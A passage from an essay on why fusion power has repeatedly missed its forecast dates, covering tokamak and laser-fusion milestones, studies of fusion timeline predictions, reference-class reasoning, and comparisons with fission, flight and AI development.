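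TFTR's record slightly overstates its performance. Its plasma was at about 500 million degrees, hotter than is most useful, which raised the triple product without a matching rise in gain. JET did better on gain, which matters more. In 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating, a gain of 0.63, which is still the highest in any tokamak. JET also set records for the total energy from one experiment, with 59 megajoules in 2021 and 69 in 2023. The gain in those runs was only 0.33 and 0.37, but their purpose was to practice long pulses for ITER.

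Laser fusion advanced in jumps. In the early 1960s, the Livermore physicist John Nuckolls estimated that about 1,000 joules of laser light would be enough to create fusion conditions. It took two million, according to the laboratory's director, Kim Budil, who recounted the estimate in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). Livermore built larger and larger lasers, ending with the National Ignition Facility, which it finished in 2009 and expected to succeed by 2012.

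That deadline passed, and in 2019 the best shot still produced fusion energy equal to only about 3 percent of the laser energy. That rose to 9 percent in February 2021 and 69 percent that August. On December 5, 2022, the facility produced 3.1 megajoules of fusion energy from 2 megajoules of laser light, a gain of 1.5 and the first gain above 1 anywhere. By April 2025 it had exceeded a gain of 1 eight times, with a record of 4.13.

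The rise was so steep because fusion in this fuel produces fast helium nuclei, and once enough of them deposit their energy in the fuel, it heats up further and burns more. The gain still varied a good deal from shot to shot. It was 1.89 in July 2023 and 1.26 in October.

None of this was close to a power plant. The lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the fusion energy released was about 1 percent of the electricity used in the 2022 experiment and about 3 percent in the 2025 record. Livermore built the facility mainly for nuclear weapons research and had little reason to make the lasers efficient, so a purpose-built plant would do better, but it would have to fire its lasers several times a second.

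### Forty-five statements

Takeda and colleagues tested the joke that fusion is always thirty years away. They found 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that mentioned how long fusion would take, and sorted the statements into those about a first demonstration plant and those about a first commercial one. They fitted a curve to the demonstration dates and concluded that the joke is wrong. On their curve, the predicted wait for a demonstration plant was 19.3 years three decades before the study, 28.3 years two decades before, 27.8 years one decade before, and 17.8 years at the time of the study.

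Adding each wait to the year in which it applied gives the date that people were expecting.

| Year | Fitted wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

If the curve is right, the expected date slipped by 29 years over the first two decades and then did not change over the next decade. That stability would be meaningful evidence about fusion's progress, because the expected date would stay the same if the work were on schedule.

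The curve deserves little trust. Only one statement about a demonstration plant predates 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion energy "was 10 or 20 years away," in the past tense. The figure of 19.3 years for 1992 is therefore based only on that remark and the shape of the curve. The curve is a parabola that peaks in 2006, so it must fall on both sides. It reaches zero in about 2031 and also in about 1981, when nobody had a fusion plant or expected one immediately.

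Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, in which the predicted wait shrinks by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and by 4.3 for a commercial one. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two slopes, but the table and the next sentence give them correctly.) Neither slope is statistically significant (p = 0.21 and 0.17), and lines at least this steep would appear fairly often if there were no trend. Even with the wait shrinking by 2.5 years per decade, the predicted date for a demonstration plant still slips by 7.5 years per decade.

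At least a dozen of the 45 statements are versions of the joke. The dataset includes one article's mention of the "old joke" that fusion has always been 50 years away as an estimate of 50 years. It also includes a book by the physicist Francis Chen, who brought up the saying in order to dispel it. Another of the jokes comes from a chapter that Takeda co-wrote. Takeda and colleagues defend including the jokes by arguing that people who quote a number probably share the feeling behind it. Some may, but Chen didn't, and a study meant to test the joke shouldn't count it as evidence.

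With the jokes removed, a straight line through the 15 remaining commercial estimates falls somewhat faster, at about 6 years per decade, but the trend is still not statistically significant.

Some of the serious statements aren't independent estimates either. The 2005 edition of a book on fusion said that a plant could be supplying the grid within 30 years. The 2012 edition repeated this, and the study counts both, although the implied date had moved from 2035 to 2042 with no sign that the estimate had been reconsidered. Several other statements say "at least" 20, 25 or 50 years. The study treats these minimums as best guesses, which makes the predicted waits look shorter than intended.

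The list is more useful when read one item at a time. In 1989, a committee on magnetic fusion reported that large-scale commercial use would come in 2015 at the earliest, and probably in 2030 or later. Nothing has yet proved that wrong. A 2016 article predicted that commercial fusion electricity was probably ten years away, but 2026 is nearly over and it has not arrived.

### Where fusion stood in late 2026

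ITER, the largest project, has seven partners, including the European Union, China and the United States. It should eventually produce ten times as much fusion power as it takes to heat the plasma. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. The machine is now scheduled to run on deuterium and tritium in 2039.

Assembly has gone well recently. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine sections almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). They installed the seventh that November, and ITER expects to install the last two by the middle of 2027, according to the Chinese news agency Xinhua (罗, 2026, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*). But being almost six months ahead of a 2024 schedule is a small recovery, and ITER will not generate electricity even if everything works.

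SPARC may get there much sooner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building it, aims for a gain of at least 2, and Wurzel and Hsu list 2027 as the company's date, after an earlier target of 2025. On the company's own blog, Shankland (2026) writes in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* that it is confident SPARC will be the second machine in the world to pass a gain of 1. Investors seem to agree, since the company raised $1 billion in the summer of 2026, on top of $863 million the year before (World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026)). It has also published five peer-reviewed papers on the physics of ARC, the commercial plant it hopes to run in the early 2030s, according to Proctor (2026), in *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant*. Outsiders can check the reasoning in those papers, but the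 prediction can't be tested until SPARC is running.

Helion, a company near Seattle, has made the boldest promises and recently softened them. Neuhauser (2026) compared its statements over time in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Helion once said that its prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity, or more electricity than the machine uses, as soon as 2024. It now says only that Polaris will demonstrate electricity from fusion, which requires converting just some of the fusion energy into electricity. Its first commercial plant, Orion, was supposed to produce electricity for Microsoft by 2028. Helion now says on its website that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining them, and an executive has ruled out reaching the full 50 megawatts before 2029 or 2030.

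Two physicists also published papers in 2026 that question whether Helion's approach can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Karl Lackner doubted that the fuel's nuclei could stay much hotter than its electrons, as Helion's design requires. Helion answers that it can recover electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates assume, and before the nuclei cool. It publishes less than its competitors, so outsiders can't easily judge this answer. *Helion funding round grows to $500M* (Stiffler, 2026) reported that the company still added $35 million to its latest funding round a week after Neuhauser's article appeared.

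Pacific Fusion, which compresses its fuel with electrical pulses instead of using a tokamak or lasers, broke ground on a $1 billion test facility in New Mexico in August 2026. It aims for net energy gain by 2030, according to Heatmap News' *Pacific Fusion Just Broke Ground on a $1 Billion Test Reactor* (2026). All of these targets are the companies' own, and companies that depend on investment have good reason to choose early dates. The targets are also for different events. A gain of 2 in SPARC's plasma, some electricity from Polaris and a grid connection for Orion would all make headlines as the arrival of fusion power, but none would mean that a plant could sell electricity at a profit.

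### Why it has taken so long

Plasma turned out to be far harder to control than anyone expected in the 1950s. Bhabha and Cockcroft made their forecasts before physicists had seen most of the ways it escapes. Nuckolls was wrong by a factor of 2,000 for a similar reason, since his calculations treated the fuel as perfectly symmetrical. Physicists also had a pleasant surprise in 1982, when they found that a plasma heated strongly enough can suddenly settle into a state that holds its heat much better. ITER's design depends on this state, but researchers could not reliably predict how much heating it takes until a team in Lausanne published a model that could in 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma*.

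People who work on fusion tend to give more weight to funding. The physicist Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, argues in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away* that governments funded the field at a "sub-critical" level for decades. Budgets rose after the oil crises of the 1970s and collapsed when oil became cheap again. He thinks the program then stagnated for twenty years because nobody invested enough to solve all the problems. He has an interest in blaming funding, but the timing is consistent with his account. The triple product stopped rising in the mid-1990s, just as American spending fell by about a third in a single year. TFTR shut down in 1997, and the United States pulled out of ITER for several years soon after.

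I̶t doesn't follow that the 1976 plan would have worked with full funding.

To have a plant running by 1990, engineers would have had to settle its design in the early 1980s, when physicists had only just discovered the plasma state that ITER relies on and did not yet understand it. With a crash program, physicists might have discovered it sooner, but engineers might also have built a very expensive plant that didn't work. American budgets can't fully explain the delay, since Europe, Japan and the Soviet Union had large programs of their own.

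A tokamak loses heat through its surface, so a bigger one holds its heat longer. For decades the surest way to improve tokamaks was to build bigger ones, and each step cost more and took longer. T-3 and its successors followed one another every few years. Design work on JET started in 1973, but the machine didn't run until 1983 and reached its best gain in 1997. In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev discussed the project that became ITER, and its first full experiments are scheduled for 2039, 54 years later.

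A forecaster who treats each year since 1997 as a trial would count 29 failures to beat the energy gain JET reached that year. Treating each deuterium-tritium tokamak designed to exceed that gain as a trial would give no failures, because nobody has finished one. SPARC is interesting partly because newer superconducting magnets produce much stronger fields, which let a small tokamak match the performance of a large one. If that succeeds, the next few steps could take years instead of decades.

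The optimism of fusion's advocates helps explain why the predicted dates were wrong, though it didn't cause the leaking plasmas or late magnets. Most of the dates came from people who were running a program, asking for a budget or raising capital. They planned from the details of their own machine, much as Kahneman's textbook team planned from the details of its own project. Some in the field were more cautious, as the 1989 committee shows, but cautious estimates don't attract much press or investment.

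My reading of the evidence would be too strong if it assigned shares to these causes, because they feed one another.

Fusion's difficult physics required big machines, which needed steady funding, and missed dates made governments less willing to provide it. The recent growth in private investment allows a partial test of this explanation. Paz-Soldan reproduces figures showing that total private investment was close to zero until about 2015, then reached about $1 billion by 2020 and roughly $7 billion by 2024. If money and slow machines were the main obstacles, SPARC should exceed a gain of 1 within a few years of starting up. If it falls well short despite ample funding, the physics caused more of the delay than Paz-Soldan thinks.

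## What long development histories imply about sudden arrival

The history of fusion is weak evidence that other promised breakthroughs, including AGI, will probably take just as long. People often cite it as a reason to doubt that any great technology will arrive suddenly, because capable physicists have worked on fusion since about 1950 and still have no power station. But fusion is a single case, and people chose it because it has been slow.

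### Famous for being late

Fusion is as hand-picked an example as the airplane and the atomic bomb. It comes to mind because it is late, just as the other two come to mind because they surprised people. Technologies that arrived roughly when engineers expected them are easier to overlook. Because fusion was chosen for its outcome, it shows only that a program based on sound physics can go on for 75 years without reaching its goal.

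We can add one such case, fusion, to Davidson's list to estimate how much it should change a forecast. His 11 successes took 860 years in total, or one success per 78 years. Fusion adds 75 years and no success, so the rate falls to 11 successes in 935 years, or one per 85 years. The chance that a technology of this kind succeeds within a decade falls from 12 percent to 11 percent. Adding every unfinished project could lower it much further, but that would require listing the obscure projects as well as fusion.

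*How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?* (Gross, Hanna and colleagues, 2018) covers a wider class of cases. It follows 13 technologies from the first laboratory prototype to widespread use, which it defines as 20 percent of the largest number ever in use (or, for power stations, 20 percent of the largest capacity). Here are seven of them.

| Technology and market | Years from invention to first commercial use | Years from then to widespread use | Total |
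|---|---|---|---|
| Flat-screen (LCD) television, worldwide | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Video recorder, UK | 19 | 8 | 27 |
| Nuclear power, France | 18 | 21 | 39 |
| Wind power, Denmark | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Combined-cycle gas turbine, UK | 41 | 5 | 46 |
| Solar power, Germany | 37 | 18 | 55 |
| Car, US | 23 | 46 | 69 |

The median is 32 years for all 13 technologies, 43 for the four ways of generating electricity, and 27 for the other nine. Those four took 18 to 41 years to reach their first commercial use. Fusion has had no commercial use after 75 years, so it looks exceptionally slow.

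Part of the difference comes from the choice of starting date. Gross and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories made in 1954, although scientists had established in the late 1870s that light produces electricity in selenium. If we counted from the discovery of the underlying physics, as people usually do for fusion, solar power would have taken more than 110 years to reach its first commercial use.

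The class also leaves out failures, because Gross and colleagues deliberately chose successful technologies, mostly because good data existed for them. They counted LED lights at 24 years even though LEDs made up only 0.6 percent of the bulbs in British homes, which treats an unfinished case as a finished one. The car's 69 years, by contrast, is misleadingly long. Americans kept buying more cars all century, so the number on the road in 1954 was only a fifth of the number in 2014, but few people in 1954 would have considered the car new.

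Someone who prefers a faster answer can find a reference class that gives one. *How Long Will It Take?* (Sovacool, 2016) describes ten energy transitions that affected almost a billion people and took between 1 and 16 years. In Fouquet's *Historical energy transitions*, the fastest transition in any one sector took thirty years. Sovacool counts roughly a decade for French nuclear power, while Gross and colleagues count 39 years. Both figures are reasonable, because Sovacool measured France's switch to nuclear electricity and Gross and colleagues started in 1941, before anyone had built a reactor.

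### What 75 years of failure imply

Davidson's formula for waiting times depends on how long fusion has gone without success, not on how famous it is. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N and n years have passed without success, the chance of success in the next m years is m ÷ (N + n + m − 1). For fusion, success means a plant that sells electricity, n is 75 and m is 10.

| First-trial probability | Chance of failing for 75 years | Chance of success in the next 10 years | Median remaining wait |
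|---|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 80% | 2.6% | 374 years |
| 1/100 | 57% | 5.4% | 174 years |
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.3% | 12% | 76 years |

As with AGI, a long record of failure is evidence mainly against forecasts of quick success. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of success within ten years was 3.2 percent at the start and is still 2.6 percent after 75 years of failure. A forecaster who began by giving the three rows equal weight would now weight them at about 58, 41 and 1 percent, and put the chance of success within ten years at about 4 percent.

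Fusion, a different milestone, shows that the formula leaves out important evidence. At the end of 2021, after about 71 years of trying, nobody had produced more fusion energy than the laser light or heating that went into the chamber. The three rows would have put the chance of this happening in the next ten years at between 2.6 and 12 percent, and the laser at Livermore did it within one year. This doesn't refute the formula, since unlikely things happen. But the fusion energy from Livermore's best shot had risen from 3 percent of the laser energy to 69 percent in about two years, and that rise was a far better guide than the number of years that had passed.

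Companies' own timelines imply a much higher chance than 4 percent. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that Commonwealth Fusion Systems, Helion and a third American company, TAE Technologies, all say they will deliver commercial plants by the early 2030s. To get from the middle row to even odds of a plant within ten years, a forecaster would need evidence that is about 17 times as likely if a plant is coming by then as if one isn't.

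Fusion start-ups raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026). To illustrate with an invented figure, if this money tripled the number of attempts per year, the next ten years would count as 30 trials, and the chance in the middle row would rise to 30 ÷ 204, or 15 percent.

### A wait that grows with the program

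Under Laplace's rule, the median remaining wait is one year longer than the time already spent. The plasma physicist Peter Turchi heard almost the same forecast from fusion researchers for most of his sixty-year career. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) concludes that "the only time scale is the elapsed time." He recalls that researchers promised fusion in ten more years after ten years of work, then in twenty more after twenty, and in thirty more after thirty.

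If he is right, the briefings were worthless as forecasts, because anyone who knew the program's age could have produced the same figures. But published estimates fit this pattern poorly.

| Forecast | Years of research since 1950 | Predicted wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cockcroft, 1958 | 8 | about 20 years |
| Committee on magnetic fusion, 1989 | 39 | at least 26 years, probably 41 or more |
| European roadmap, 2012 | 62 | 38 years |
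| Three companies, 2026 | 76 | about 5 years |

Only the committee's estimate is close to the age of the program. Cockcroft's was much longer, and the two recent ones are much shorter. The forecasts are for somewhat different events, but that can hardly explain a seventy-year gap. Turchi was recalling what people had promised in briefings, and the retelling probably made the series somewhat neater than it was.

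The joke that fusion is always thirty years away describes a different pattern, in which the wait never changes. A cesium-137 atom behaves this way. Its half-life is about thirty years, so however long it has already lasted, it has an even chance of lasting thirty more. If a technology had a constant 2.3 percent chance of success each year, forecasters could correctly say every year until it succeeded that it was thirty years away. It would have an 18 percent chance of still not existing after 75 years. So a date that keeps moving doesn't prove that the forecasters had poor judgment. But real forecasters usually gave a date as if they had a schedule, in which case the remaining time should have shrunk as the years passed.

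### A long wait and a fast finish

Even a correct forecast that a technology will take a long time to reach the market is little help in predicting how fast it will spread afterward. Among the technologies that Gross and colleagues followed, excluding LEDs, the time before first commercial use had almost no correlation (about −0.1) with the time from then to widespread use. A dozen cases are too few to rule out a relationship, but they give no reason to expect a technology that was slow to reach the market to spread slowly too.

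British gas turbines are the extreme case, with 41 years followed by 5. A European restriction kept power companies from burning natural gas between 1975 and 1990. Companies rushed to build a type of plant that engineers elsewhere had already refined when the restriction ended, just as Britain was opening its electricity market to competition. Someone who had watched only Britain would have seen little change for decades and then a sudden shift.

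Flight is a better-known example. In 1799 the English landowner George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design for an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail for control and a separate means of propulsion. Airplanes still have this basic layout. One of his gliders carried a man across a Yorkshire valley in 1853, but Cayley knew that steam engines were far too heavy for the power they produced. In the 1890s the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him.

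The first powered flight came 104 years after Cayley's disc, but airplanes developed quickly over the next 11 years. The Wrights' first flight, in December 1903, lasted 12 seconds. Two years later they flew 24 miles. Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel in 1909, and an airline in Florida began scheduled flights on January 1, 1914. By that August, when the First World War began, European armies had hundreds of airplanes.

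At the end of 1902, a forecaster who applied Laplace's rule to the years since Cayley's disc would have put the chance of powered flight in 1903 at 1 percent. Counting from the first light gasoline engines, in 1885, gives about 5 percent. Both figures are low, but the second is better reasoned because most of the nineteenth century hardly counts as a trial of powered flight.

Neural networks also had to wait for another industry. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated the perceptron, a simple network that learned to tell patterns apart, and newspapers reported that later versions would walk, talk and be conscious. Interest collapsed after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest perceptrons could not learn some easy distinctions. A good way to train networks with several layers became widely known in 1986, and by the late 1990s banks were using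 such networks to read checks. But large networks needed more data and far more computing power than researchers then had.

Much of the computing power came from hardware made for video games. AlexNet, which won a 2012 image-recognition contest, ran on two gaming graphics chips. It came 54 years after Rosenblatt's perceptron but only ten years before ChatGPT.

Fusion may also be getting its missing part from other fields. *Economic aspects of the deployment of fusion energy* (Lopes Cardozo, 2019) lists robotics, computing and high-temperature superconductors among the outside advances that could make a smaller plant possible. SPARC's magnets use materials from the same family as the 1987 superconductor, which was one of the ten large jumps that AI Impacts found. Flight and neural networks are also hand-picked cases, so they show that a long wait can end quickly, but not that it usually does.

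### Why fission took four years

If the length of the wait doesn't show whether a breakthrough is near, a forecaster has to look for what speeds or delays it. Fission is a good comparison for fusion because both are nuclear physics and fission developed much faster. Chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor on December 2, 1942.

The comparison is only fair between similar events. The Chicago reactor was an experiment that sustained a reaction but generated no electricity, so it should be compared with the Livermore shot of 2022 rather than a fusion power station. Even then, fission took 4 years to reach this stage and fusion took about 72. A fusion power station should be compared with a commercial fission reactor, and France had its first by the end of 1959, 21 years after fission was discovered.

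When a uranium atom splits, it releases two or three neutrons. Physicists use k for the average number of these that go on to split another atom. Each round of splitting multiplies the reaction by k, so a hundred rounds reduce it to 37 percent of its original size if k is 0.99, but multiply it by 2.7 if k is 1.01. Fermi's team could push k past the threshold of 1 by stacking more uranium and graphite. They counted neutrons as the pile grew and worked out in advance roughly which layer would be enough, so the result didn't surprise them, though it would have astonished the public.

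Fusion has a threshold as well. A fifth of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion stays in the plasma and heats it. Suppose this self-heating replaces a share x of the heat that the plasma loses. Outside heating has to supply the remaining 1 − x, while the total fusion power is 5x, so the gain is

5x ÷ (1 − x).

The gain is 1 when x is a sixth, 10 when x is two-thirds and 25 when x is five-sixths. Since x is proportional to the triple product, a fivefold increase in the triple product can raise the gain 25-fold. Late progress could therefore look very sudden on a graph of gain.

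But getting a plasma close to the threshold is much harder than it was with the uranium pile in Chicago. Making a pile bigger reduces the share of neutrons that leak out, whereas heating a plasma creates new ways for it to escape. The sudden switch to better confinement that Lee describes helps, but physicists took decades to learn when to expect it.

The cost and length of each trial can affect how quickly a technology develops. In the autumn of 1942, the Chicago group built 16 small test piles in two months, then stacked the reactor itself in about two weeks. The partners in ITER, a fusion project, signed their agreement in 2006 and expect its main experiments in 2039.

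Lopes Cardozo shows how slow construction would hold fusion back even after the first plant worked. In their early growth, wind and solar power doubled about every 2.5 years, or grew tenfold in about 8 years. A fusion plant would take around 10 years to build, license and start. To match that growth, investors would have to order ten plants before the demonstration plants had run, and then a hundred before those ten had run, so builders could learn little from the earlier plants' mistakes.

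If fusion doubled every 6 years, the ten doublings from 100 megawatts to 100 gigawatts would take 60 years instead of 25. With demonstration plants around 2060, fusion would supply little of the world's energy before the twenty-second century. Lopes Cardozo thinks smaller plants that are quick to build could save decades, but leaves it to others to judge whether they are possible.

Turchi offers electric rocket propulsion as an encouraging precedent. Engineers used to joke that it was always thirty years away, but it now drives hundreds of spacecraft. He attributes this success to frequent trials with a short turnaround, and fears that fusion experiments are too expensive to run this way. Turchi works for a company developing compact fusion machines, so he has a stake in small experiments, but his argument is consistent with Lopes Cardozo's.

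The Manhattan Project tried several ways of making bomb material and needed only one to work. *Technology Forecasting* suggests asking how many ways there are to build each component, and whether any step is a bottleneck with no way around it. Tokamaks, lasers and electrical pulses heat fusion fuel in quite different ways, but any plant that burns deuterium and tritium has to breed tritium and withstand the neutrons, so start-ups with different kinds of machine could all get stuck at the same bottlenecks.

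Fission reactors had buyers before they were ready for power stations. Governments wanted them for plutonium and then for submarines, and that work paid for much of the technology power stations later used. Fusion machines that don't quite work have had few customers, but weapons testing is now one use for them. The test facility that Pacific Fusion is building in Albuquerque will expose weapon parts to conditions like those in a nuclear blast, according to nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026). Such work could keep a fusion company in business while it learns, though a machine that suits weapons testing might not suit a power station.

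The United States had spent about $2 billion on the atomic bomb by 1945 and hardly cared what each bomb cost. Fusion budgets, by contrast, rose and fell with the price of oil. Gibney puts private investment in fusion at almost $10 billion over the past decade, but fusion companies have to persuade investors who expect a return.

With one fast case and one slow one, we can't tell which of these differences mattered most. They also affect one another, since money pays for trials and selling products brings in more of it. Anyone explaining a known result will find features that fit it, so a proper test would score a long list of technologies on each feature before looking up how long each took to develop.

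### Design complexity

Malhotra and Schmidt (2020), in *Accelerating Low-Carbon Innovation*, came closer to such a test. They reviewed published data on how fast low-carbon technologies get cheaper and explained the differences by two features. The first, design complexity, depends on how many parts a technology has and how strongly they affect one another. The second, the need for customization, is how much each unit must be adapted to its location or user.

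In Roberts's interview *Which technologies get cheaper over time, and why?*, Schmidt suggested judging a technology's complexity by whether changing one part means changing many others. A phone works as before with a larger battery of the same voltage, but a wind turbine with longer blades may fall apart. Solar panels are simple and look the same everywhere, while nuclear plants are complex and often customized, which is the worst combination. Engineers who improve a nuclear plant have to wait for the next one to find out whether the change worked. Complex technologies are also extremely hard to simulate or test in a laboratory, according to IIT Delhi's *New study highlights the role of international coordination in promoting innovation* (2020).

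A technology can be too simple to improve much. Schmidt's example is the stone axe, which takes about five steps to make. A solar panel has a simple design but takes hundreds of steps to manufacture, and most of the cost savings came from improving those steps.

The usual measure is the experience rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time total production doubles. At a rate of 20 percent, cost halves after about three doublings. That takes about 8 years if production doubles every 2.5 years and 19 years if it doubles every 6. So a technology whose total production doubles slowly also gets cheaper slowly, even at the same experience rate, and complex technologies tend to have lower rates.

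By these standards, fusion should do badly. A fusion plant combines a vacuum chamber, superconducting magnets and a power station, and Lopes Cardozo considers it inherently much more complex than a fission reactor. But Malhotra and Schmidt explain how prices fall once a technology exists, not when it first works. Complexity doesn't reliably predict how fast a technology spreads, either. Schmidt classes combined-cycle gas plants as complex, yet they finished fastest in the data of Gross and colleagues, while simple solar panels took 55 years.

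### How AI scores

On most of these features, AI resembles fission more than fusion.

| Feature | Fission, 1938–42 | Fusion | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Yes, and easy to approach | Yes, but hard to approach | Likely for some tasks, unknown for AGI |
| Length of a trial | Weeks | Years or decades | Hours to months |
| Alternative routes | Several | Several, with shared bottlenecks | Many, with shared bottlenecks |
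| Products along the way | Few, but a government paid | Few | Many |
| Funding | Large and urgent | Uneven, now rising | Very large |
| Design | Simple | Very complex | Complex, but easy to copy |

Thresholds are likely wherever a job has many steps. If an AI system has to get 50 steps right in a row, it finishes 0.5 percent of the time when it is 90 percent reliable at each step, 61 percent of the time at 99 percent, and 95 percent of the time at 99.9 percent. Steady progress in reliability would then make the system useful abruptly. This is a simplification, since a system that notices its mistakes can recover from them.

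AI research might also have something like Fermi's k. If each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the added difficulty of finding the next one, progress accelerates. Otherwise, it levels off. The smooth history of chess programs doesn't show which will happen, because those programs did not do research.

AI experiments are shorter and cheaper than fusion experiments. Researchers can test an idea on a small model in hours and release an improved model to millions of users at once. But some results appear only in large models, which can take months to train in data centers that take years to build. If progress comes to depend on ever larger models, AI development will start to look more like that of tokamaks, which grew until each step took decades.

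There are many ways to design and train an AI model, but nearly all of them need a lot of electricity and advanced chips from a handful of factories. A war or a shortage could delay them all at once, much as a tritium shortage could delay different approaches to fusion.

AI's clearest advantage over fusion is that developers can sell unfinished versions. A chatbot that falls far short of AGI can still write code, and income from selling it helps pay for the next one. Funding can still disappear, as it did in the 1970s and late 1980s when AI fell short of its sponsors' expectations. Today's spending is based on the assumption that income will keep growing.

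A large model is extremely complex by Schmidt's test, because changing one part can alter its behavior in ways nobody can predict. This complexity has delayed AI much less than it has delayed nuclear power, probably because developers can train another model and see what happens. A finished model is also perfectly standardized, because every copy is identical. Customization comes later, when a hospital or factory has to fit the model into its own records, rules and machines. This could slow adoption much as it did with electric motors.

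Fermi could also measure k as the pile grew and see how far it was from 1. Similarly, fusion researchers can compare their triple product with the one a power plant needs. AI developers have plenty of test scores, but no agreed measure of how far they are from AGI.

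## How forecasts from past cases have fared

Nobody can yet say who was right about AGI or commercial fusion power, but many older technology forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Hardly any started by counting outcomes in a reference class of similar past cases, the way Flyvbjerg's forecasts of rail costs do. Most came from people who combined trends, precedents and knowledge of their field, so the accuracy of these forecasts is only indirect evidence of how well forecasting from past cases works.

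### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts grade the list on a five-point scale from "Bingo" down to "What?" About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average grade of "Okay" or better, which counted as correct.

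About 80 percent of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. The judges gave some of their best grades to the forecasts of satellite broadcasts to homes and widespread business use of computers, and some of their worst to those of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

Albright's explanation is that computers and communications were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so people could extrapolate. That is plausible, but it is easier to see in hindsight which trends would last. Aircraft had also been getting faster for sixty years by 1967, but airliners today cruise at about the same speed as they did then.

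Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, also inferred their confidence from a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at even money, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one imply a probability of 83 percent, so they must have thought each of the main 100 even more likely than that. A 45 percent success rate therefore makes them look extremely overconfident. But nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same innovations, so we can't tell whether their contemporaries would have done better.

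### Why old forecasts are hard to score

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine features of past forecasts and found that only two, method and time range, made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when. The predicted dates were as likely to be too late as too early.

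There seems to be no general rule that technologies arrive later or earlier than forecast, even though fusion has taken longer than expected and powered flight came sooner than Wilbur Wright predicted. This finding needs some caution because any comparison of dates has to account for events that still haven't happened. Leaving them out would hide the most optimistic forecasts.

Luke Muehlhauser searched for studies of how past long-range forecasts fared, to find out how far a grant-maker could rely on forecasts of ten years or more. His report for Open Philanthropy, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), concludes that it is hard to learn much from these studies. Some old forecasts are precise enough to check, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 (it reached about 370). Others are too vague, such as a 1964 forecast that put "reliable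 weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without defining "reliable." Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities or a simple extrapolation to compare their forecasts with.

Muehlhauser paid the team behind the 2013 study to examine long-range forecasts, and some of the grades were very strange. The team treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. It therefore graded a 1975 forecast of which antennas would track spacecraft in 1985 as 13 years off, because the antennas were already in place in 1972. The collection also includes a correct forecast that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, even though it doesn't predict when anything would happen.

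Results can depend as much on which forecasters are assessed as on how their forecasts are graded. The engineer Dan Luu disagreed with reviewers who had judged futurists fairly favorably, and reviewed the well-known futurists on Wikipedia's list. Luu scored Ray Kurzweil at 7 percent, the physicist Michio Kaku at 3 percent and Patrick Dixon at 10 percent, and found several others too vague to score. Poor forecasters tended to apply one big idea, such as exponential progress, to every subject, and seldom examined their past errors.

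Luu also scored some people with better records. The programmer Steve Yegge got 50 percent, which Luu attributed to deep knowledge of the software industry. The economist Bryan Caplan got 100 percent, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, so a perfect record doesn't require much foresight. But Luu took the futurists from somebody else's list and the better forecasters from memory, and acknowledged that this could bias the comparison. The evidence that the futurists forecast badly is therefore stronger than the evidence that deep knowledge helps, which comes from hand-picked successes.

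### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To*, analyzed 95 predictions of when AI would match human intelligence. People most often put it 15 to 25 years away, and the predictions that had already failed looked much like the newer ones. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced that result to a spreadsheet error, and the two researchers agreed.

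The remaining finding resembles the joke that fusion is always decades away. A date 15 to 25 years away is close enough to interest people, but few will remember the forecast when the date arrives. Like taw's class of prophecies about a new world, a base rate drawn from the study would be better evidence about the forecasters than about AI. Someone reading it in 2012 could easily have concluded that people who expect human-level AI soon have always been wrong, and used that as the base rate.

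### Superforecasters and experts

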